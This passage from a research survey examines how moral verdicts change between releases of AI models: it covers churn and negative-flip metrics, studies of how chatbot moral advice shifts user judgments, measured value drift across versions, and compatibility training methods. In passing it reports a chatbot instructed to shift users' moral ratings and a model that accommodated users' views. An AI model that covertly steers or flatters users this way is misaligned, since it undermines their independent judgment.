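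### What users learn without feedback

The game showed players after every round whether the advice had been right. Someone who asks a model whether they were wrong to break a promise to a friend gets no such feedback. The friend may be angry or forgiving, but neither reaction shows whether breaking the promise was wrong.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions with factual answers to test how much feedback matters. In one experiment, students discussed five questions, mostly about physics and probability, with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. The AI was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very confident about.

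| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Students got no feedback | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

The difference in the second row could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the last question was one the student felt unsure about, which is closer to the situation of someone seeking advice. The AI with the perfect record persuaded 90% of students, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%.

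People may learn more from years of use than the students did from five conversations. Users can also check some advice against what they already know. In the first conversation, about a question the student felt sure of, the AI changed students' minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. A user with firm views on clear moral cases could test a model on those and then decide whether to trust it on harder ones. This is probably the best way to extend the trust argument to moral advice.

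The evidence is mixed on whether people base their trust in AI moral advice on its past performance. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that once people had seen that GPT-4's ethical advice was good, they preferred AI advice in 47% of dilemmas, up from 27%. But three studies by Landes and co-authors (2026) on how people revise moral judgments after advice from a language model suggest that people decide whether to defer to each response separately, not on the basis of past performance.

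Even without feedback, users can learn what verdicts a model usually gives. Let e(x) be the verdict a user expects. An update preserves that user's correct expectations if

for every x: if h₁(x) = e(x), then h₂(x) = e(x)

This condition does not depend on which answers are right. To satisfy it for every possible user, the new model would have to give the old verdict in every case, which means zero churn. So if compatibility is meant to keep a model predictable, churn is a better measure than BTC. Churn counts corrections against the update, and a correction surprises the user as much as a new mistake does.

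Unpredictable verdicts can do harm even when nobody knows which one is right. Suppose a manager asks a model whether employees have behaved wrongly, and an update changes the model's verdict between two complaints about the same conduct. One employee gets a reprimand and the other does not, which is unfair whichever verdict was correct.

### Two users and one update

BTC has a further problem when users disagree about what is right. Suppose Ruth and Omar ask a model about the same ten broken promises. They agree that breaking four of them was wrong. Ruth thinks breaking the other six, such as the lift to the food bank, was also wrong, but Omar thinks it was acceptable. The old model's verdicts match Omar's in all ten cases, while the new model answers "wrong" every time.

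| | By Ruth's standards | By Omar's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| New model right | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| BTC | 4 / 4 = 100% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Churn | 60% | 60% |

On these cases, the update is globally compatible by Ruth's standards but not by Omar's. If Omar trusted the old model on any of the six disputed cases, the update isn't locally compatible with him either. If the next version restored the old verdicts, BTC for that update would be 40% by Ruth's standards and 100% by Omar's.

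When there are only two possible verdicts and two users disagree about a case, any change to the model's verdict replaces an answer one of them considers right with one they consider wrong. An update can therefore be globally compatible by both users' standards only if it changes no verdicts on cases where they disagree. If a model has users on both sides of every contested case, full compatibility for everyone requires zero churn on those cases.

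The example assumes that Omar wants a model that agrees with him. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that people often choose an adviser that disagrees with them. In the study, 121 adults filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw three chatbots' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. The first chatbot appealed to the participant's values and recommended the option those values favoured. The second recommended the same option for other reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite. When asked which they would consult, participants chose the third chatbot 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%.

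Omar might therefore accept a reversed verdict if the new model still reasoned from things he cares about. But participants saw all three replies side by side, so they could choose the dissenting chatbot without losing the others' advice. The questionnaire, not the participants, also determined which option counted as theirs. The preference faded when they considered using the chatbots for new tasks. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about consulting one and 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf.

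Ruth and Omar may not even have received the same verdicts from the old model. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour*, a 2026 experiment on charitable donations, reports that the language model came to resemble the people it advised by accommodating their views. This suggests that two users with opposed views could each believe the same model agrees with them. A test that sends every model the same short question would not detect this accommodation.

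### Whether familiar moral mistakes are worth keeping

Echterhoff and colleagues extend the trust argument to wrong answers. They argue that a new model that cannot answer a question correctly should at least repeat the old model's mistake, which users have learned to work around. They did not test this on users, but it is plausible for arithmetic, where someone who knows that a model often gets long division wrong can use a calculator.

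A consistent moral bias can be useful in the same way. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still works for someone who knows about it. If Ruth has learned that the old model is lenient about promises, she can discount its "acceptable" and take its "wrong" very seriously. The new model is stricter, so its "wrong" is weaker evidence. If she doesn't know this and asks about a case on which she has no firm view, she may give the verdict too much weight. The update could therefore mislead her even though its BTC is 100% by her standards.

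But this only works if users notice the bias and correct for it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think* describes a study of 767 people in which ChatGPT's moral advice influenced participants' judgments, although 80% believed it would not influence them.

Users may also adopt the model's standard as their own. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with a chatbot. For half of the acts, the researchers instructed the chatbot to change the person's rating. When it argued for stricter standards, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and to 7.0 two weeks later. Participants found the chatbot that tried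 to change their ratings no less likeable than a neutral one.

The sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the result for stricter standards. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, although Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. A model that is merely lenient may also have less effect than one instructed to persuade. However, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations, some with more than 200 exchanges, in which users repeatedly asked an AI whether their choices were acceptable and often adopted its standards without moral reasoning of their own. These users have no way to work around a mistake that the model makes consistently, and hearing it repeatedly may reinforce it.

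Moral mistakes also differ from arithmetic ones in whom they harm. If a model excuses broken promises too easily, the person harmed is the friend left waiting at the restaurant, who may never have used the model and so could not have learned to work around its mistakes. Echterhoff and colleagues' argument is therefore convincing for users who know a model's bias and can weigh its advice against their own view, but in general it is a weak reason to preserve a moral mistake.

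### How people respond to changed advice

No published study appears to have tested how people react when a new version of a model reverses an earlier version's moral advice. The closest research on updates concerns companion apps. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) includes an experiment in which users imagined various updates to their AI companions. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares public reviews of Character AI across versions of the app but does not follow individual users through an update.

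There is better evidence on what happens when different people receive opposite advice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), participants read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. They then judged whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people, a version of the trolley problem. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who correctly recalled the advice and its source.

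| Source and form of advice | Approved of pushing after advice in favour | Approved of pushing after advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without reasons | 78% | 19% |

If an update reversed ChatGPT's reasoned advice and users responded as these participants did, approval would change by 43 percentage points. That is a large effect, but it comes from one extreme dilemma, and no participant saw both pieces of advice, so someone who remembered the old verdict might respond differently. In a dissertation on moral advice, Wolff gave people conflicting recommendations from an AI and a human at the same time. Participants relied on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, not on which adviser gave it.

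In December 2022, ChatGPT gave both pieces of advice on this dilemma in answer to differently worded questions. Krügel and colleagues report that it later stopped recommending either option, so people who asked again would have received no verdict.

People who say they distrust AI's moral advice may still be influenced by it. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with more than 2,600 participants, who trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones even when both gave the same advice. Among participants in the trolley experiment who followed the advice, those who had read ChatGPT's reasoned advice rated its moral authority at 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, while others rated the "moral advisor" at 3.2. ChatGPT's advice still had a large effect on participants' judgments.

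Judgments about a hypothetical trolley may overstate how much advice affects behaviour. In the donation experiment, participants rated language models as more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, yet final donations did not differ between participants advised by a model, those advised by a person and those given no advice.

People who know that a system has changed may assume that a reversal is a correction. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this tendency in *Assessing Policy Updates*, using a simple game in which people corrected an AI player's moves and then judged whether its updated version was better. Showing both versions side by side in a situation where their results differed most helped people notice when an update had made the player worse.

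A developer could show users the moral cases on which a new model's verdict has changed. This would warn both Ruth and Omar without deciding which of them is right. Bansal and colleagues caution that explaining updates takes users' time, that developers may release updates often, and that the changes often can't be summarized accurately.

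## What has been measured about moral verdicts across released versions

To show users which moral verdicts an update changed, a developer must compare the two versions case by case. No published study appears to have done this for successive releases and reported an NFR or a BTC. Researchers have mostly compared averages, such as how strongly each version favours pedestrians over passengers, or how severely it rates disloyalty. These averages show that moral answers change between releases, and some imply a minimum number of changed verdicts.

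Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations* (2026) tracked moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan lists it among several tests of deployed models and points out that all of them were published without a figure for the smallest change they could detect.

### Changes under an unchanged name

The most recent item-by-item data come from political questions. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot configurations (Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings) twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Each scored 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country's population, and rated 15 hypothetical reforms on a separate scale. The sign of a score works much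 like a verdict, although the scores concern consequences rather than right and wrong.

Two answers from the same configuration on the same day had opposite signs less than 1% of the time for Claude, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. Two different configurations gave opposite signs 4.3% of the time on average. Some actions divided the answers far more than others. Expanded parole and asylum admissions, for example, got a positive score in 54% of answers, a negative one in 29% and zero in the rest.

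Vasilyev also found three changes in the services during the month that the companies did not present to users as new models. After Mistral moved the account to a new interface on 27 September, the average size of its scores for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50 and its confidence from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and both stayed lower for the rest of the month. On six days, Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data and rated the reforms as less important and less contested.

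Opus 5 gave more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. At the higher effort setting, it scored 14% of the actions as zero on those days, compared with 2.5% or less at other times. Counting only sign reversals would miss most of this change, because a move from +2 to 0 does not reverse the sign. A moral test that counts only changes between "acceptable" and "wrong" would likewise miss changes to a neutral answer.

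Vasilyev kept questioning Opus 5 after Opus 5.5 came out, so the study does not compare the two releases. Other studies have followed political answers across updates. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models over more than 100 days. According to Vasilyev's summary, it found gradual drift and sudden changes, only some of which coincided with known updates. It measured how closely each answer's text matched a reference answer, so a change in wording could count as drift even if the opinion stayed the same.

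Two studies found that chatbots' political leanings moved to the right over time. *“Turning right”?* (2025) gave several versions of ChatGPT the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with one economic and one social scale. Newer versions scored further right than older ones but remained on the libertarian left. Vasilyev also cites a 36-week study by Nogueira and colleagues (2026), which found a small rightward drift in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, often at new releases, along with more hedging. More hedging may make a model appear to move towards the centre even if its answers don't support any opposing view, so hedging and political drift need to be measured separately.

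### Value surveys and resistance to argument

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about what people consider important. They put 150,000 queries to each model and converted the answers into scores on ten values, including tradition, security and benevolence. They report that the answers became more concentrated and their average shifted from GPT-2 to GPT-5 and across generations of Qwen and Llama.

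The figures for recent GPT models do not show steady movement in one direction.

| Model | Spread of its answers | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.099 | 1.079 |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 | 1.027 |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 |

GPT-5's answers were more spread out than GPT-3.5's, so the narrowing since GPT-2 did not continue through every later release. These measures describe each model's answers as a whole, so they cannot show how many individual answers changed.

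A model's first answer is only part of how it handles a moral question, since users often argue back. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested how eight models respond to counterarguments on 78 dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm. Each model first placed itself on a seven-point scale. The researchers then reminded it of its answer and gave it an argument for a position one to six steps away on the other side of the scale. They measured how much probability moved from the old answer to the one the argument supported.

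Seven of the eight models tended to shift their answers more readily toward nearby positions than distant ones. The exception, DeepSeek-V3.2, shifted most toward positions four steps away. The pattern usually changed at 2.3 to 3.6 steps for older or smaller models and at 4.0 to 4.6 for newer ones. Newer models therefore shifted toward a wider range of positions, but resisted more sharply beyond that range. When the argument was for a position two steps away, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to that position 70% of the probability its old answer lost, and Qwen-3.7-Max moved 80%. GPT-4o never moved more than 58%.

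The two groups mix companies and model sizes, so this is weak evidence about any particular update. The pair closest to a direct succession is GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, with thresholds of 3.6 and 4.5 steps. Only five of the eight thresholds were precise. Still, the experiment identifies a kind of change that flip counts miss. An old and a new model might both say at first that breaking the promise was acceptable, but a user could persuade only the new one to change its verdict.

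*The Moving Target* (2026) is closer to an ordinary comparison of releases. It tested three successive generations in each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks covering topics such as truthfulness, social bias and needless refusals. The average change in score between neighbouring generations was well above the level expected from chance, even when any one benchmark or model line was left out. The paper concludes that developers should not carry a trust score over to a new release without retesting.

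Most of these questions do not ask for a moral verdict, however, and the audit reports changes in scores instead of flips.

### Whether newer models are closer to people

Several studies measure the distance between a model's moral answers and those of a human group. The result depends on the group chosen and the kind of question. Two of the studies have conflicting results on whether bigger models give answers closer to people's.

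*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions. In each dilemma, a driverless car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups, which differ in features such as age, number and whether they are crossing legally. Takemoto calculated how strongly each of nine features affected a model's choices and compared these effects with those for people. On average, a model with ten times as many parameters was about 21% closer to people.

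After Takemoto controlled for model size, release date did not help predict a model's distance from human preferences (p = 0.76). However, 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. The result also doesn't show that successive versions gave the same answers, because a model can reverse its preference while its distance changes little. For example, if people favour pedestrians slightly, with an effect of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, a model that moved from −0.7 to +0.7 would go from 0.8 away to 0.6 away.

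*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found the opposite relation between size and distance. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). Each description mainly concerned one kind of moral or social norm, such as care, fairness, loyalty or authority. One described an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company had done.

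For nearly every company, larger and more capable models tended to be further from the average ratings of a US sample than earlier and smaller models. The larger, more capable models treated disloyalty and disobedience as less serious than people did, and harm and unfairness as more serious.

The findings probably conflict partly because the studies used different questions. Models may become more like people in preferring to save more lives and less like them in how they judge an employee's jokes. Unlike Takemoto, Kirgis also did not separate the effect of release date from the effects of size and capability. Neither study supports a general claim that updates move models' moral judgments closer to people's or further away.

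*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) compared reasons instead of verdicts. It used a psychological test in which respondents say which considerations matter most in a dilemma, and answers that rely on general principles score higher. The score fell from 56.4 for one version of ChatGPT to 51.6 for a later one. Scores varied widely between runs of the same model, so some of this drop may be noise. A version could also score lower while recommending the same action in every dilemma.

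### The minimum churn behind an average shift

Some shifts in average preferences between versions imply that many individual verdicts changed. A 2024 comparison of 52 models, from the same line of research as Takemoto's, included several versions of some models. Between versions, GPT-3.5's preference for saving people who obey the law fell from 0.7 to about 0. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from favouring passengers (−0.7) to favouring pedestrians (+0.7). GPT-4's preferences barely changed.

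To turn these effects into numbers of verdicts, a reader needs to know what they measure. The method in Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, asks a model to choose between two cases and calculates the average change in a group's probability of survival when one feature changes. A positive effect for the passenger-or-pedestrian feature means that the model favours pedestrians. Let *s* be the share of passenger-against-pedestrian dilemmas in which a model saves the pedestrians. It saves the passengers in the rest, so

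effect = *s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1

An effect of −0.7 means that the old Gemini version saved the pedestrians in 15% of these dilemmas. An effect of +0.7 means that the new version saved them in 85%. The share rose by 70 percentage points, which is half the change in the effect. If both versions answered the same dilemmas, at least 70% of the verdicts must have changed:

minimum churn = | *s*_new − *s*_old | = | effect_new − effect_old | / 2

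The calculation assumes that the measured effect comes only from dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians. Including dilemmas with pedestrians on both sides would weaken the effect, because one group of pedestrians dies whatever the model chooses. If they were included, the model's choices between passengers and pedestrians must have changed by more than 70 points to produce the same shift.

The two shares also set an upper limit:

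maximum churn = the smaller of *s*_old + *s*_new and 2 − *s*_old − *s*_new

The table shows both limits for the two reported shifts and for two hypothetical models whose averages did not change. The GPT-3.5 row assumes that the dilemmas are between a law-abiding group and a law-breaking one.

| Preference | Effect, old to new | Share of choices, old to new | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, for pedestrians | −0.7 to +0.7 | 15% to 85% | 70–100% |
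| GPT-3.5, for the law-abiding | 0.7 to 0 | 85% to 50% | 35–65% |
| Strong and unchanged | 0.7 to 0.7 | 85% to 85% | 0–30% |
| Absent and unchanged | 0 to 0 | 50% to 50% | 0–100% |

GPT-4's small shift is therefore weak evidence that its verdicts stayed the same. In the last row of the table, the new model could reverse every verdict and still have the same average, provided it made equal numbers of reversals in each direction. Fewer flips can be hidden when a model has a strong preference. If it saves one group 85% of the time, at most 15% of its verdicts can flip in each direction without changing the average.

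Random variation in a model's answers does not lower the minimum. If the old Gemini version had a 15% chance of saving the pedestrians in every dilemma and the new one had an 85% chance, single answers from the two versions would differ 74.5% of the time, which is above the 70% minimum.

Refusals can lower the minimum share of verdicts that changed, because Takemoto's method leaves out answers that do not choose a case. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 chose a case in about 95% of dilemmas and a small Llama 2 model in about 80%, while a larger Llama 2 model almost never did. If each Gemini version had declined to choose in 5% of dilemmas, the old one would have saved the pedestrians in 14.25% of all dilemmas and the new one in 80.75%. The old version would have saved the pedestrians or refused in only 19.25% of dilemmas, so at least 61.5% of all verdicts would have changed from saving the passengers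 to saving the pedestrians.

An NFR still needs a reference answer. Ignoring refusals, the Gemini update has an NFR between 0% and 15% if the reference answer always favours pedestrians, and between 70% and 85% if it always favours passengers.

A change in the average rating also implies a minimum share of ratings that changed. On Kirgis's scale from 0 to 4, a single rating can change by at most four points, so if a new version's average rating of disloyalty fell by half a point, at least 12.5% of its ratings must have changed. The true share would probably be much higher, since few ratings would move the full four points.

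### What a case-by-case comparison would need

The closest published figures on moral verdict flips come from comparing two settings of one model rather than two releases. Madur compared models with reasoning on and off, and the majority verdict from three answers changed in 9% of scenarios for Qwen3.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 6% for GPT-5.5, and 1% each for Claude and Gemini. With only 100 scenarios, 1% is a single changed verdict. The same calculation would work for an old and a new release.

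Existing data could already answer part of the question:

- Takemoto's 2026 study gave the same 10,000 dilemmas to all standard models, and its models include DeepSeek V3, V3.1 and V3.2. Anyone with the individual answers could calculate the churn between these versions. An NFR would also require a reference answer for each dilemma, which the nine average human effects do not provide.
- *The Moving Target* collected 36,000 answers to individual questions. Where a question has an answer key, the audit's data could produce an NFR and a BTC, though mainly for truthfulness and bias.
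- Vasilyev's public dataset has 28 scores per action from Mistral before its system changed and 32 afterwards. That is enough to look for reversals on individual actions. But both answers on any one day came from the same prompt, so they are not fully independent.

A study of moral verdicts would have to give both versions the same cases, several times each, and publish the answers. For every case, it should record how often each version gave each verdict, including refusals and neutral answers, and how many people in each human group endorsed each verdict. Let *a* be the share of the old model's answers that match the reference answer in one case, and *b* the share for the new model. Then, for single answers,

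expected NFR = average of *a*(1 − *b*) over all cases

expected BTC = sum of *ab* / sum of *a*

If the old model is right nine times out of ten and the new one four times out of ten, the case adds an expected 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 negative flips. If both are right nine times out of ten, it still adds 0.09, even though accuracy has not changed. The study would therefore also need to report how often each version disagrees with itself. Kaplan cites one version comparison that did this, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024), which compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023 and reported self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

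Self-disagreement may become a smaller problem in later releases. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* found that larger and later models within a family tended to be almost evenly split on fewer cases. If so, fewer of the differences between two versions will be noise, and more will be cases in which both versions confidently give opposite verdicts. However, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which were rarely split on the original scenarios, often reversed their verdicts when the researchers added emotional details or changed the consequences. A comparison that used only the original scenarios could therefore show two releases agreeing and miss differences in how they respond to such changes.

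## How models are trained to stay compatible with their predecessors

Comparing two versions shows which verdicts have flipped, but only after the new model exists. To prevent negative flips, a developer has to change how the new model is trained or combine it with the old one. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the reference answer a low probability. The ordinary loss doesn't depend on the old model, so compatibility training adds a term that does.

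### Extra weight on cases the old model got right

Bansal and colleagues proposed the simplest version. For each training case,

ordinary loss = −ln(probability the new model gives the reference answer)

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss if the old model was right, otherwise 0)

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much weight training gives to compatibility. Suppose the reference answer for a broken promise is "acceptable" and the new model gives that answer a probability of 40%. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. With λ = 2, the total loss stays at 0.92 if the old model got the case wrong but rises to 2.75 if the old model got it right, so training in effect counts cases the old model got right three times.

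Two variants use the old model's probabilities as the target in the added term. The imitation penalty does this for every case, and strict imitation does it only where the old model was right. If the old model gave the correct verdict "acceptable" 70%, both penalties are lowest when the new model also gives it 70%, so they discourage the new model from giving it 95%, even when that is justified. If the old model gave the right answer only 20%, the imitation penalty also pulls the new model towards that mistake.

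Bansal and colleagues compared the three penalties on predictions of reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans. The first penalty gave the best combination of performance and compatibility on all three tasks. The old models had learned from only 200 examples, so their probabilities were poor targets. Small values of λ improved compatibility with little loss of performance, while large values reduced it more.

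The same penalty worked much less well on image classifiers. When Yan and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 network on ImageNet, the penalty lowered NFR only from 6.44% to 5.72%. On the iNaturalist photographs, NFR rose from 7.8% to 11.1%. They found it hard to choose a weight large enough to matter that did not make the network memorise the training examples. Logistic regression has far fewer parameters, so it can memorise less, which may be why the penalty worked for Bansal and colleagues. Language models can memorise a great deal, so giving some moral cases extra weight would probably not be enough.

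### Focal distillation

Yan and colleagues' own method, focal distillation, compares the two models' full outputs. Before a classifier computes probabilities, it gives each possible answer a raw score called a logit. The method penalises the distance between the old and new logits, and the penalty is larger where the old model was right:

total loss = ordinary loss + weight × distance

distance = ½ × sum of (new logit − old logit)² over all possible answers

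weight = α + β if the old model was right, and α if it was wrong

Suppose the old model's logits are 2 for "acceptable" and 0 for "wrong", and the new model's are 0.5 and 1. The distance is ½ × (1.5² + 1²) = 1.625. Yan and colleagues set the base weight α to 1 and the extra weight β, which applies only when the old model was right, to 5. The penalty is therefore (1 + 5) × 1.625 = 9.75 if the reference answer is "acceptable" and 1 × 1.625 = 1.625 if it is "wrong".

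Using the distance between probabilities reduced the negative flip rate effectively only after the logits were divided by a large number, such as 100. This division makes the measure behave much like the logit distance.

The table gives the ImageNet results for retraining ResNet-18.

| How the new model was trained | Error rate | NFR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on the old model's right answers | 29.3% | 5.72% |
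| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks as old and new models | 26.0% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by only 0.2 points. The method in the ensemble row also replaces the old model with an ensemble, so it is not a direct alternative.

The two weights matter in a way that is easy to get wrong:

| Base weight α | Extra weight β | Error rate | NFR |
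|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.3% | 6.44% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.5% | 5.25% |
| 1 | 0 | 31.1% | 3.90% |
| 1 | 1 | 30.6% | 2.75% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.5% | 2.35% |
| 1 | 10 | 30.4% | 2.39% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.6% | 6.94% |

Copying the old model only where it was right (second row) prevented fewer negative flips than ordinary distillation (third row), which copies the old model everywhere. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples to avoid these flips. The best settings therefore also pull the new model towards the old one's mistakes, which may prevent some positive flips. With an extra weight of 20 (last row), NFR was higher than with no compatibility training.

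The benefit was smaller when the new model differed from the old one in more than its random initialization. When ResNet-18 was upgraded to the larger ResNet-50, focal distillation lowered NFR from 4.9% to 2.9% but reduced the accuracy gain from 4.4 points to about 3.7. When the new model had to learn twice as many categories as the old one, NFR fell from 8.1% to 7.1% at best.

Xie and colleagues applied distillation to language tasks. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* reports that they first set out to minimise the ordinary loss while keeping NFR at zero or below a chosen level. They then replaced that limit with a distillation penalty. The number of flips changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training, whereas the distance between the old and new models' outputs does. A developer could likewise aim for no negative flips on life-threatening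 cases, but the penalty would not guarantee this, and the developer would have to test the model on new cases to see how close it came.

### Averaging out the accidents of training

Ensembles reduce flips without copying the old model. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) explain why in *ELODI*. Retraining a network from different random starting points makes its logits on a given case vary around an average. If their variance is *v*, the difference between two networks of the same design has variance 2*v*, and the difference between two ensembles of *m* networks each has variance 2*v*/*m*. With 16 networks in each ensemble, the typical difference is a quarter as large as between single networks, so fewer answers change. The researchers trained 256 copies of ResNet-18 and found that the differences between ensembles shrank as predicted.

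Averaging an ensemble's outputs removes only the random part of the difference between the old and new models. If the two networks have different designs, their average logits also differ, and adding more copies to each ensemble does not remove that difference. In a moral test, ensembles should likewise remove flips caused by chance in training, but not consistent changes caused by new training data.

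Running 16 networks for every question is expensive. The ELODI method gets most of the benefit from one:

1. Train eight copies of the new model from different random starting points.
2. Average their logits on each training case.
3. Train a single model on the reference answers, with a penalty for departing from the average logits of the ten highest-scoring answers.
4. Release the single model and discard the copies.

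In the upgrade from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ELODI lowered NFR from 4.30% to 2.11% and the error rate from 24.7% to 23.1%. Focal distillation reached an NFR of 2.92% in the same comparison, with an error rate of 26.5%. On a test of sorting news articles into four topics, ELODI lowered the NFR between two versions of BERT from 0.93% to 0.29%.

These results hold only if the developer trained the old model by the same method. If it was trained in the ordinary way, Zhao and colleagues add a second penalty for departing from the old model's logits. Few developers could afford to train eight large language models from scratch. In the news experiment, though, all the copies of BERT started from the same general-purpose model and differed only in their final training for the task. This suggests that a developer could save money by repeating only the stage that teaches moral verdicts, although doing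 so would not average out random differences from earlier stages.

### When the new model has more possible answers

Some updates add possible answers. For example, a developer might let a model that could only answer "acceptable" or "wrong" also answer "no verdict". The updated model may then answer "no verdict" in cases that the old model judged correctly.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* deals with this problem in image classifiers by giving the new answers an artificial advantage during training:

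training logit = logit + *k* for a new answer, and the unchanged logit for an old one

Suppose the right answer is "acceptable", with a logit of 2, and "no verdict" has a logit of 1. If *k* is 1.5, training adds it to the "no verdict" logit, giving 2.5, which is higher than the logit for "acceptable". To reduce its loss, the model must widen the gap between the two original logits. The developer removes *k* after training, which leaves "acceptable" with a larger lead than it would have had if *k* had never been added.

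By itself, this would make the model use the new answers too rarely, so the method adds focal distillation from both the old model and a new one trained normally on all the answers. On ImageNet, with 500 old categories and 500 new ones, NFR was 9.15% after ordinary training. It fell to 7.71% with the artificial advantage alone, to 7.55% with focal distillation from the old model alone, and to 6.02% with the full method. The full method raised the overall error rate from 32.9% to 34.1%, but a variant that compares probabilities instead of logits reached an NFR of 6.09% without raising the error rate.

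The method assumes that the old cases keep their reference answers. The label "wolf" on a photograph is still correct after a developer adds a category for coyotes. But if a developer adds the verdict "required" to a set that had only "acceptable" and "wrong", the best answer for a nurse who reports a dangerous mistake may change from "acceptable" to "required". The developer would have to revise such reference answers first, or the new model would be trained to keep the outdated verdict.

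### An adapter for language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so its training loss covers every token in a reference text. Echterhoff and colleagues apply compatibility training at this level. Their method, MUSCLE, leaves the general-purpose model unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that fits the model to a particular task:

1. Train one adapter for the old model and another for the new model on the same task.
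2. Copy the new model's adapter and continue training the copy.
3. At each token of the reference text, check whether the copy's most probable token is correct. If it is, penalise the distance from the new model's probabilities. If it isn't, penalise the distance from the old model's.

The third step also applies where the old model was wrong, so the training can preserve familiar mistakes too.

The results depended heavily on how much the two versions differed. HellaSwag, in the table, is a multiple-choice test of language understanding.

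| Update | Test | NFR without MUSCLE | NFR with MUSCLE | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 10.3% | 6.1% | +6.6 points |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | HellaSwag | 2.5% | 2.3% | +0.1 points |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 3.1% | 3.3% | −0.2 points |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 5.9% | 4.2% | +2.5 points |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 2.0% | 2.0% | −3.0 points |

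The first row is the paper's best result, a 40% reduction in NFR. The two Llama models had almost equal accuracy on this test. Phi 1.5 was far more accurate than Phi 1, and MUSCLE reduced the NFR of that update by only about 1–5% on the multiple-choice tests. In the last row, the old model had so few correct answers to preserve that copying it lowered accuracy.

Part of the 40% reduction comes from the higher accuracy. Relative NFR, which adjusts for accuracy, fell by about a fifth, from 52% to 41%.

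On PIQA, a test of practical common sense, Echterhoff and colleagues compared several rules for when to copy the old model. The rule they chose reduced NFR by 34%, compared with 26% for copying the old model at every token and 20% for copying it only where it was right. In focal distillation, copying only the right answers was also less effective than copying everything.

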